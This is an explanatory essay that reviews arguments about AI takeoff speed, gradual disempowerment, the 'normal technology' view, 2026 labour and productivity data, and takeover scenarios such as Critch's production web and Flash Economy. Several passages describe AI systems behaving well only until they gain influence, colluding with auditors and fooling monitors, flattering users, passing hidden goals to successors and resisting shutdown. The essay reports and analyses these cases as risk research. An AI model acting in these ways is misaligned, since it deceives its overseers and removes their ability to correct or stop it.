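If AI needs years of practice in real jobs before it can do most of them well, as Reed argues, businesses and governments will rely on it long before any single system could overpower them. Many people who expect a slow takeoff consider this reliance the main danger. Organisations that let AI make decisions will outperform those that don't, so competition will push all of them to hand over more decisions. Institutions have served people partly because they needed people to do the work, pay taxes and fight wars. If AI makes people unnecessary for all this, institutions will have less reason to serve them, and people will lose the influence they would need to reverse the change.

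This could happen without any system seizing power or any company gaining a decisive lead. But it requires people's dependence on AI to grow faster than their ability to correct mistakes. A slow takeoff gives both time to grow, so slowness alone does not make external deployment dangerous.

### Measurable goals and automated companies

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) thought AI failure was more likely to be a "slow-rolling catastrophe" than to fit the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. In this catastrophe, machine learning makes society much better at reaching the goals it can measure than the goals it can't. A police force, for example, can count reported crimes more easily than it can measure how safe people are. An AI that tries thousands of ways to lower the count may find that discouraging reports works better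 than preventing crimes. If the same thing happens in companies, schools and ministries, the figures keep improving while people lose track of what the figures were meant to represent.

Christiano also described a more abrupt ending. Training might produce some systems that try to expand their own influence and behave well only while good behavior earns them trust. A war or natural disaster could make a few of them fail, which would cause others to fail. People could not switch them off because society would no longer work without them. The fault begins in training, inside a company, but wide adoption makes it irreversible.

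In an interview with AXRP (2021), Christiano argued that people could not simply take back work they had delegated to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. They would have no other way to get it done, and the AI workforce would be powerful enough to stop them from taking it back.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the mathematician Andrew Critch, describes a scenario that doesn't require influence-seeking systems. A robust agent-agnostic process continues in much the same way whoever carries out its parts. Critch's most obvious examples are wars and economies. For instance, appointing a kinder manager at one company does not end a price war.

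In Critch's story, companies buy software that advises managers, and the software gradually takes over the managers' jobs. The most automated companies make deals faster, so others copy them. Automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another, until together they can operate without anyone else. Critch calls this the "production web". People find it increasingly hard to understand or regulate what these companies do. Eventually the companies use up or ruin things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

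One objection is that the companies in the production web have shareholders, who also need drinking water. A company whose AI served them would automate just as thoroughly, so competition alone does not explain why a company would kill its shareholders. Pollution suggests an explanation, since a factory owner breathes the same air as everyone else, but closing one factory barely makes that air cleaner. However, governments have often reduced pollution by imposing the same rules on every factory, so the production web ends in disaster only if governments also fail to regulate these companies.

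### The economy, culture and the state

In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain how governments might fail. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, without any sudden takeover. They start from the claim that these systems now serve human interests fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems depend on human work and thought. AI could remove that dependence even if it always did what its users asked.

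People have economic influence because companies need them as workers and customers. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how this influence might decline. In its scenario, a financial firm starts using AI traders that do better than human ones, and its competitors follow. The firms that adopt AI first become more successful, so they have no reason to feel that they are losing control. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI, and the share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy, so few boards try this again.

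Culture has also been protected, though less obviously, because a movement that persuaded its members to stop working or eating would not last long. The ideas that survived were therefore mostly compatible with keeping people alive and productive. If AI does the work, a society can adopt much more harmful ideas without its economy suffering. AI may also produce most of what people read and watch, and media companies could use it to make entertainment as addictive as possible.

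The state depends on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials. If AI companies pay most of the tax and AI systems do most of the jobs, governments can neglect their citizens and still function. Politicians may also rely on AI to recommend, draft and interpret laws. They would still hold office but might not understand the systems well enough to change what the state does.

Normally, a failure in one of these systems leads to pressure from the others. For example, voters can demand regulation when companies behave badly. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI would weaken all three at once:

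| System | What gives people influence | How AI could reduce it | Effect on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work and spending | Companies need fewer workers, and wages fall | People have less money to support parties, campaigns and media, while AI-run companies have more |
| Culture | Making, choosing and spreading ideas | AI makes most content and shapes what people want | Voters and consumers find it harder to agree on what is wrong |
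| State | Taxes, public service and votes | AI provides the revenue and does the work | Governments have less reason to protect people's income or to regulate companies |

Kulveit and colleagues wrote that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan to stop this process, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough. They thought the process could even end in human extinction, because people need a large share of the world's resources to live well and might no longer be able to secure them.

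### A state that no longer needs its citizens' work

In a hypothetical country, for example, the government collects 100 units of revenue a year, 80 from taxes on workers' pay and spending and 20 from taxes on profits. If the government bans an opposition party and a quarter of all workers go on strike, its revenue falls by at least a fifth for as long as the strike lasts.

Twenty years later, AI does most of the work. Government revenue has tripled to 300 units, but only 15 come from workers, while two companies that run data centres pay 100 each. The same strike would now cost the government little more than 1% of its revenue, whereas losing either company would cost it a third. When a dry summer forces the government to choose between water for households and cooling for data centres, it has a strong reason to choose the data centres.

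Citizens can still vote the government out, but most now live on benefits funded by the two companies' taxes. A party that promises to put households first must explain how it would fund these benefits if a company left. Nobody has rigged the election and every AI system has worked as intended, but many voters will decide that the risk of losing their benefits is too great.

Something similar can happen in countries that live off oil, which is why the writers Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version the "intelligence curse". The outcome is not inevitable, since Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy with generous public services. But Norway had strong institutions before it found oil, and like every country so far, it still needs its people's work, including in its hospitals and armed forces.

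### Owners, leaders and their advisers

In this example, the owners of the two companies have become more powerful. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought accepts that most citizens could lose power in this way but doubts that everyone would. People who no longer earn wages can still own companies, and AI could invest their money for them. If AI systems don't earn wages either, all income goes to human owners. If they do, governments can tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. Davidson therefore expects extreme concentration of power among humans, which is a serious problem but a different one from humanity as a whole losing power.

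Kulveit replied under Davidson's post that property is only as secure as the state that protects it. This matters more when people cannot earn a living, because people without wages, like pensioners, usually can't rebuild savings they lose. Kulveit also pointed out that people can own money in name without having any say over it. For example, Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and it descends from 13th-century customs collectors. The king once had real control over the revenue and how to spend it, but now has almost none.

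Another commenter thought this example supported the opposite conclusion, because English kings' loss of power was neither smooth nor unnoticed. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, James II lost his throne, and later monarchs gave up most of their remaining powers after seeing what had happened to others, including Louis XVI of France. On this reading, the equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover in some countries followed by surrender in the rest, which resembles the scenarios people usually associate with a fast takeoff. The history supports Kulveit's claim that formal power can become empty, but it is weaker evidence that those who hold such power would fail to see the change coming.

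Davidson finds it particularly hard to see how presidents and the heads of AI companies could lose control. Only a few countries and companies are in the lead, and if developers have solved alignment, the leaders of each can have truthful, superintelligent advisers who warn them that competition is leading to disaster and help them agree to stop. Kulveit answers that a few dozen people do not really control large institutions. An AI that works for the US government could be loyal to the government as an institution, in which case officials might end up just approving decisions that AI makes. It could instead be loyal to the president personally, but that would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and many people would resist it.

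Davidson responds that officials could see this happening and change the AI's goals. An AI loyal to the state should also pursue the state's official aims, which include protecting its people. This is a strong reply as long as officials can still change the system and agree on how. It is less reassuring if any country that pauses to do so would fall behind its rivals.

Ordinary people could have loyal AI advisers too, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has recommended this as one of the best ways to address the problem. Kulveit agrees in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025) that it would help, but thinks companies and states would benefit more. Someone who sues a large company today can sometimes outwit its lawyers, because both sides depend on human brains. In future, the company could pay for a much more capable AI than the person suing it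 can afford. The company's AI systems could also share information and follow a single plan, whereas millions of personal advisers would have to reconcile the aims of millions of people.

Commenters on Kulveit's post suggested ways around this. One proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful AI representative, and that these representatives debate under fixed rules, as in a parliament. Another expected AI representatives with shared values to coordinate much better than human negotiators do. Kulveit concludes that people would still need a state designed to preserve their influence. An AI parliament doesn't avoid this requirement, since a government has to set it up and obey its decisions.

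People may also not want honest advice. Davidson's attempt at the strongest case for gradual disempowerment depended on a culture in which people prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and hundreds of others adapt their models for customers. Anyone who wants to keep up has to use AI that diverts more than 99% of the value it creates to its own ends. Those who object are a shrinking minority, and others treat their warnings as personal attacks. Davidson found the scenario more convincing than expected, but still thought a change on this scale unlikely.

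A small-scale comparison comes from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines cases where AI gives today's users a distorted picture of reality or leads them to judgements that are not really their own. Following an AI's advice is not harmful in itself, and users can stop. The wider process that Kulveit and colleagues describe is more permanent because people lose their place in the systems that make decisions. *Who's in Charge?* also predicts that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If so, the pressure to defer to AI could reach individual workers well before any company runs without people.

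### Whether the argument needs misalignment

Davidson estimates that the disempowerment of all humans after developers solve alignment is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Kulveit thinks much of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Gradual disempowerment can happen with aligned AI if "aligned" means roughly doing what the developer wants and approves of, but it is ruled out by definition if "aligned" means working for the good of all humanity.

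In the invented country, ordinary citizens lost influence even though no AI pursued a goal that its developers or users didn't intend. The argument can therefore explain why most people could lose power without assuming misalignment, but it probably has to assume either misalignment or very intense competition to explain why the most powerful people would lose it too.

Davidson also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. If handing over the economy takes years, millions of AIs, each working more than 100 times as fast as a human researcher, could spend those years improving alignment. They would probably succeed unless they were misaligned enough to sabotage the work, in which case the main danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. But this reply assumes that someone pays for the research, and a company that earns more when its AI flatters customers may not want to fix the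 flattery.

Even complete success at alignment might not settle whether people should hand over control. Davidson thinks withholding decisions from aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. 80,000 Hours likewise says that some futures in which AI runs society could be very good for people. The danger is that people give up control without meaning to and cannot get it back if they regret it.

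### Time to respond

A gradual process should be easier to stop than a coup. Davidson argues that most of the work can wait, because people will understand the problem much better once it begins and can then use powerful AI to help solve it. Some researchers go further and expect slow adoption to keep AI risk in general manageable.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička makes a related criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), objecting that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. In their account, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people have often organised against new technologies and changed how others used them. What people believe about AI can also matter as much as what it does, as when a rumour ruins a healthy bank because enough customers withdraw their money.

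This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth, but a weaker reason to think slow takeoff is safe, because Jedlička expects the opposition itself to cause severe disruption. Conflict could break out before the most advanced systems exist, because people expect them. The risk would still lie mainly outside the AI companies, but it could arrive suddenly.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a test for when such changes become irreversible. Humans are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and have no realistic way to restore it. People often delegate decisions without losing the ability to take back control. Passengers let a pilot fly the plane, for example, but a regulator can still ground the airline. The case for waiting depends on people noticing the loss of influence while they can still reverse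 it. Christiano's 100 billion AI employees are a reason to doubt that they will, since delegation brings benefits early and keeps getting harder to reverse.

### The same process after a fast takeoff

Gradual disempowerment could also follow a fast takeoff. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, considers it a major part of the problem even in worlds that would have survived the faster threats. Suppose a company develops superintelligence within months, keeps it under control and sells access to it. Every business and ministry could then hand most of its decisions to the system almost at once, and competition might disempower people in two years instead of twenty. Critch describes a much faster version of the production web, called the Flash Economy.

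This compressed version is most plausible if several organisations have similar systems. If one company is far ahead, competition puts less pressure on it to give up control, and the main danger is what that company or its AI decides to do. An obedient superintelligence might also help people design better institutions in time. But elections, court cases and new laws would take as long as before, so people would have far fewer chances to correct a mistake than in a slow takeoff.

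Economy-wide adoption is therefore dangerous in faster takeoffs too. A slower takeoff mainly reduces the earlier danger that a single system becomes overwhelmingly powerful before anyone has tested it properly. More time for testing does much less to stop companies and countries from competing. As takeoff gets slower, external deployment could account for a growing share of the risk even though the total risk falls.

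### Jobs and wages so far

If the argument is right, AI should first make companies less dependent on workers. There may be early signs of this in the United States. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. White-collar employment is about 31.9 million, 1.5 million below its 2005–2019 trend. It has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

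The size of the gap depends heavily on the years used for comparison. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by Gad Levanon, uses the trend from 2015 to 2019, when employment in these sectors grew by 1.9% a year, and finds a gap of roughly 3 million jobs, or about 8%. Levanon is the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, so even estimates from closely connected sources differ by a factor of two. The longer comparison period includes the recession of 2008 and 2009, which probably explains part of the difference.

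AI is also only one possible cause. The report mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) adds that some employers may be cutting costs because they expect gains from AI. It also notes that these sectors provide only about 22% of American jobs. The evidence on young workers points more directly to AI. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

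Output in the white-collar sectors kept growing while employment shrank, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). Replacing workers with AI would have this effect, but so could any other improvement in productivity.

Workers' share of national income has fallen as well. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses Commerce Department figures to report that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* also shows a record low. The 49.6 and 52.8 percent figures are not directly comparable because the two measures define workers' income and the total differently. Corporate profits reached a record share, according to International Business Times'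 *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

Most of this decline is hard to blame on current AI. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) cites a speech by Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve, who said the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. Sunil's *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low* (2026) attributes the decline to automation, globalisation and weaker unions. AI may have sped it up recently, but the overall figures cannot be used to separate AI's effect from the others.

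Neither indicator shows that humans are losing influence to AI. The labour share measures how income is divided between workers and owners, and owners are also people. If AI did all the work and humans owned all the companies, the labour share would be zero while every dollar still went to a human. A falling share could indicate growing inequality and could make governments less dependent on taxes from workers, but it does not measure who makes decisions.

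The missing jobs have the same limitation. People without office jobs can still vote, and governments can still tax AI companies or restrict what they do. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on economic policy, wants to spend revenue from AI on new jobs in care, education and public services. Voters can elect a government that enacts a proposal like this, so the second condition for permanent disempowerment, that people have no realistic way to restore their influence, does not hold.

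Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring human and AI influence directly. One measure could be how often company boards overrule their AI systems and what the companies lose by doing so. Another could be the share of government revenue that would remain if the largest AI companies left the country.

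## The view that slow diffusion keeps AI risk manageable

Slow adoption can also be a reason for optimism. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that most of its harm will come from how people use it. They think companies and regulators can manage most of this harm with the methods they already use for cars, aircraft and medicines. Narayanan has since compared AI's importance to that of the industrial revolution, so "normal" in the title doesn't mean minor.

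### Four stages with different speeds

Their forecast is mainly about diffusion, the spread of a technology into use across organisations and countries. A better model affects the economy only after someone builds a product with it, people start using the product, and organisations change how they work. Narayanan's keynote at a machine learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), illustrates these stages with software engineering. The limits in the table come mostly from the 2025 essay.

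| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models improve | Chips, cost and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | Companies build coding agents | Reliability, and knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Early adoption | Programmers learn which uses work | The time people take to change their habits |
| Adaptation | Firms may write their own software instead of buying it | Reorganising firms, retraining staff and changing laws |

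Adaptation is the slowest stage. When electricity arrived, factory owners replaced their steam engines with electric motors and gained little. It took about 40 years to work out that electric power could be delivered wherever it was needed, which let owners rearrange the whole factory around an assembly line. Narayanan expects adaptation to AI to take decades too, and says it has barely begun even in software.

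Products are slow to arrive when mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took over two decades because they had to learn on real roads. Tests can also miss serious faults. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, often because the doctor suspected sepsis.

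Narayanan's team measured reliability separately from accuracy in models released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Two agents can both score 70% on a standard benchmark, but one that always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks is useful for those tasks, while one that fails unpredictably 30% of the time is hard to trust with any of them.

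### Handling risk where people use AI

Narayanan and Kapoor think benefits and risks arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development", so faster progress in methods worries them less. They are contrasting use with invention, so deployment here includes internal use, such as an agent that runs experiments inside an AI company. But their examples are mostly from hospitals, roads and social media, where outsiders can see failures.

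Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power to change the world, and they would rather stop a system from gaining enormous power. Many people who fear superintelligence concentrate instead on giving it good goals, because they assume that a sufficiently capable system will gain such power. To limit a system's power, an organisation can give it only the access it needs, monitor what it does and make its actions reversible. The organisation can also require a system to do well at minor jobs before trusting it with important ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would never be put in charge of a factory.

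This is a good answer to the fear of a clumsy system that takes instructions too literally, but a weaker answer to the fear of a system like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, which behaves well until it has enough influence. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem that developers can address by inspecting a model's internal workings and using other AI systems to check it. OpenBrain tries both in the scenario, but the evidence is too ambiguous to persuade the people in charge.

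"AI as Normal Technology" argues that market pressure and regulation can limit accidents. The self-driving car company Cruise, for example, took more risks than its competitor Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Social media is a less reassuring example, because it is hard to show that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. Legal liability has the same weakness, and may also discourage useful development. The paper therefore puts more weight on resilience, the ability to limit damage whatever causes it. An email filter, for instance, can catch a fraudulent message even if the model that wrote it had no way to distinguish it from advertising.

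Slow diffusion does little to prevent deliberate misuse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. The risk depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. They expect defenders who invest in it to benefit, since defenders can search their own systems for flaws first. But they warn that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and call the US government's record on resilience "underwhelming". Their optimism about misuse therefore depends partly on investment that they recommend but governments have mostly not made.

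### The disagreement with gradual disempowerment

Like Kulveit and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor worry about what happens outside AI companies. They expect AI to worsen inequality, weaken the free press and help governments watch their citizens. But they think such harms are "unlikely to be existential", whereas Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could become permanent and even end in extinction.

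The crux is whether competition will force people to give up control. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They expect more and more jobs to consist of directing and checking AI, much as a crane operator controls a machine that does the lifting. But they accept that if a person must approve every decision, either the approval becomes a formality or the firm loses to a less careful competitor. This is close to the process that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Narayanan and Kapoor think firms can avoid it with lighter forms of oversight, such as audits and automatic shutdowns.

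The slow-diffusion argument is strongest while AI is unreliable. If AI eventually runs a company better without supervision, the market will reward firms that remove the supervisors. In the keynote, Narayanan calls a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people "already dystopian", even if the AI is aligned. The disagreement is then more about whether laws and politics can prevent such a future and less about whether it would be catastrophic.

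### Most of the value may lie outside research

Economic researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett reach a similar conclusion about where AI will have its main effects, but they don't assume those effects will stay modest. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they argue that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary work. They expect this to speed up economic growth, perhaps to ten times today's rate or more.

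They argue that if AI could do any job, most of the work worth automating would be outside research. US output per hour has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1988. Private research and development accounts for about 0.2 percentage points of this and public research for roughly the same, so together they explain only about a fifth of the growth. About half comes from giving workers more equipment and buildings. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

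Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will automate science first. They examined 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six can be done with abstract reasoning alone. The others involve tasks like handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They argue that by the time AI can do all of these tasks, it will be able to do most other jobs too.

If they are right, powerful systems will mostly run in external deployment, doing accounts, answering customers and operating software for millions of firms. AI companies would earn more by selling this work than by reserving their chips for research. The public would also see several waves of job losses before AI transformed science or medicine. Those losses would give governments a warning that they might not get from an intelligence explosion inside one company.

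However, the place where AI creates the most value need not be where it creates the most risk. A company could use 95% of its chips to serve customers and the other 5% to build its next model. If the AI doing that research passed a hidden goal on to the next model, the 5% could create more risk than the 95%. AI research is also much easier to automate than medical research because it requires no tissue samples.

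Erdil and Barnett also doubt that research inside one company will keep accelerating, because it would run short of chips for experiments. In US manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. If researchers and chips were equally poor substitutes, a software intelligence explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. They admit that nobody had a good estimate for AI research, and Whitfill and Wu later produced estimates for it, some above 0.7 and some below.

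### Productivity and adoption in 2026

More than a billion people now use AI, but the productivity figures show no boom. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. This is slightly above the 1.9% average that Erdil and Barnett give for the period since 1988, and at the low end of the range for the past two years.

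The number of users can overstate how much people use AI, because many use it only occasionally. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saved people about a quarter of the time they spent using it. People probably use AI more intensively now, but even a gain near the top of this range could be hard to distinguish from the effects of other causes of growth in a single year.

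Bottlenecks within jobs have a similar effect. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging take up about a third of a software engineer's work. If AI did that part instantly, the whole job would still take two thirds as long, so productivity would rise by at most half. Jones and Tonetti apply the same idea to the whole economy. In their model, slowly improving human work holds back output even after machines do most tasks. Automation makes growth accelerate, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration.

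The productivity figures therefore support the forecast of slow economic change. They are much weaker evidence that AI is safe, because Yudkowsky also expected ordinary growth right up to an AI takeover. Productivity statistics would look the same whether AI was still fairly weak or a very capable system had not yet left its developer.

A better test is how quickly AI spreads in places where failure is dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that this would stay slow, partly because of safety rules, and said they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks. *Load-Bearing*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, finds that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to protect against AI's risks. This is a serious problem for the view, because regulators may not have the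 decades it predicts.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control AI without aligning it. The pace may differ by setting. In a November talk to historians, published in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology newsletter, 2026), the speaker described people taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". A grid operator could still install AI quickly even if ordinary users change their habits slowly.

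### What the proofs change

AI has progressed much faster in mathematics. In July 2026 Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the moments of insight behind great scientific discoveries, though there might be exceptions in narrow fields. Mathematics has since become at least a very large exception. AI solved several major open problems that autumn, and then in November Claude, working with the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers.

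Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's view that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, which Yudkowsky fears includes making better AI. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035.

Ten days before the proof appeared, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, described a growing "chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. A mathematical proof is an extreme case of a checkable answer, so the Riemann result is compatible with this view. Their experiments tested open-ended tasks. They gave AI agents a few thousand dollars and a machine learning problem that human researchers had already solved but not yet published, so those researchers could judge the results and the agents could not look up the answer. Expert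 reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *At a glance*, describe this as early evidence from two case studies.

The dispute is now largely about how much of AI research can be checked. A company can easily measure whether a change makes training cheaper, but it is harder to judge which new line of research deserves a year's work. Narayanan accepts that AI could greatly improve the speed and efficiency of its successors in the near term. That alone would let a company run many more agents on the same chips.

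### Fast progress inside, slow adoption outside

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to advance quickly and diffuse slowly, but this combination can also make the leading company more powerful relative to everyone else. The company can use a new model almost immediately. Suppose a regulator takes two years to buy, test and introduce one. If software efficiency doubles every year, the regulator's model is a quarter as efficient as the newest. If it doubles every three months, the regulator's model is 1/256 as efficient. Part of this delay comes from the gap between internal use and public release, but the rest would remain even if the company released every model on the day it finished training.

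Slow diffusion also delays resilience, because hospitals and power companies need good AI tools to defend themselves, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect such organisations to adopt AI slowly. Attackers and AI companies' own research departments have far fewer rules to follow.

Kapoor and Narayanan come closest to addressing the gap between internal and public AI when they write that publicly available AI is "at most a few months" behind the frontier. They were explaining why governments cannot keep powerful AI in a few hands for long, not arguing that private use is safe. A lag of a few months is reassuring at today's pace, but it would matter far more in a fast takeoff.

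Narayanan's second answer is that the remaining obstacles lie outside the laboratory. Even a very capable model cannot skip medical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years, and automating a company's research does not automate the economy. This is a strong argument against the idea that a system could transform the world within weeks, but, like Reed's argument, it does less to rule out a system that corrupts its successors.

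Narayanan and Kapoor would also try to prevent the gap by spreading AI more widely. They oppose building organisations of AI agents that stay under the developer's control and operate alongside existing institutions, because this gives AI more autonomy and resources. They favour competition and open models instead, although they acknowledge that open models could make a superintelligence harder to control.

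Their view is also explicitly conditional. In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan defends it "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI beginning to improve itself. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests of open-ended research regularly to get early warning of such a discontinuity. But if they can test only public models, the warning will come after the deployment lag, when the company has already had months to use the model to help develop its successor.

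## Scenarios in which speed and place do not match

Some AI takeover stories combine a fast takeoff with danger outside any one company, or a slow takeoff with danger inside one. People often sort these stories by speed, by whether one AI system or many take over, and by how the systems are misaligned. The table sorts some of the best-known stories by speed and number of systems. "Fast" means AI gains most of its ability within months, and "slow" means this takes years.

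| | One system or project takes over | Many systems take over |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | "Brain in a box", in which one AI becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's | Critch's Flash Economy |
| Slow | Kokotajlo's soft takeoff leading to a decisive strategic advantage | Christiano's slow-rolling catastrophe, Critch's production web |

The brain in a box scenario fits the internal deployment hypothesis, while Christiano's catastrophe and the production web fit the external one. The Flash Economy and Kokotajlo's soft takeoff fit neither.

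In a fast takeoff scenario, the AI must be able to take over starting with almost no resources, but there is no need to explain why people kept using it, because they had no time to stop. In a slow scenario, the AI can be weaker because people have already given it factories and money. But a slow scenario needs a reason for companies to keep deploying AI for years despite accidents, and the usual one is intense competition.

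The type of misalignment affects how early the point of no return comes. In another of Christiano's slow-takeoff stories, AI systems learn to make the world look good to the people who judge them. A factory's AI colludes with the auditors, and when people discover this they install better monitoring, which works until the systems can fool that too. Systems whose goal is to avoid being shut down no longer need to look good to people once they are strong enough to resist, so they could take over sooner.

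### Fast progress that many actors share

The Flash Economy, a scenario in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, begins with a public release. A fictional company called CoinMart wants people to use its new digital currency, so on day 1 it publishes free software that can negotiate deals in ordinary language. Programmers use it to build companies run entirely by software. Five exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. Better bargaining methods earn them more money, so they rent computers and start their own AI research programmes.

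By day 150 the automated companies have deals with almost every major human company. Within six months they are building well-defended factories and mines. One automated company then builds free houses on a huge scale, and most people are delighted. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, they depend on the automated companies for basic needs and can't shut them down.

CoinMart never has an important lead, because it gives its software away on day 1. Not publishing it would have prevented the disaster only if nobody else had published something similar. The point of no return comes during external deployment, although the whole story takes little more than a year.

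The story is least convincing about physical construction. Near the end, each robot-built factory builds five more every day, so one factory could become 280,000 within a week. Real chip factories take many months to build. If construction were slower, governments would have more time to react, and the story would resemble the production web.

The story also requires advances to keep spreading after day 1. An automated company that found a much better bargaining method would have reason to keep it secret. Open-weight models now trail closed ones by four months. In the Flash Economy, that would be enough time to go from the first five automated companies to deals with most large firms. A developer that kept its best software private for that long might take over the economy alone. In Critch's version, one automated company gets ahead of its two main rivals but agrees to divide the Earth with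 them. It would have had less reason to agree if its lead had been bigger.

Critch also describes a "flash war" in which two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons and retaliate automatically. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. Letting people make the final decision doesn't help if the system misinforms them. The war would be quick, but it doesn't require a fast takeoff, since armies could install such systems after decades of gradual progress.

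### A slow takeoff that one project wins

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a gradual takeoff. The argument started from Christiano's expectation that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but move 10 to 100 times faster. Since the Industrial Revolution, a country with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's could probably have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress becomes ten times as fast, a three-year lead gives the same advantage, and if it becomes a hundred times as fast, a lead of less than four months is enough.

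On this reasoning, a one-year lead equals ten years of progress at the old pace if progress speeds up tenfold, and thirty years if it speeds up thirtyfold. A company that is slightly ahead could become unbeatable just by keeping its competitors a year behind.

Kokotajlo withdrew this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) because he had confused two measures of a project's lead: how many ideas it has that others lack, and how long the others need to catch up. If every project keeps all its ideas secret, then as progress accelerates, the leader's lead in ideas grows while its lead in time stays about the same. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, which the others can also use, its lead in ideas grows only slightly and its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

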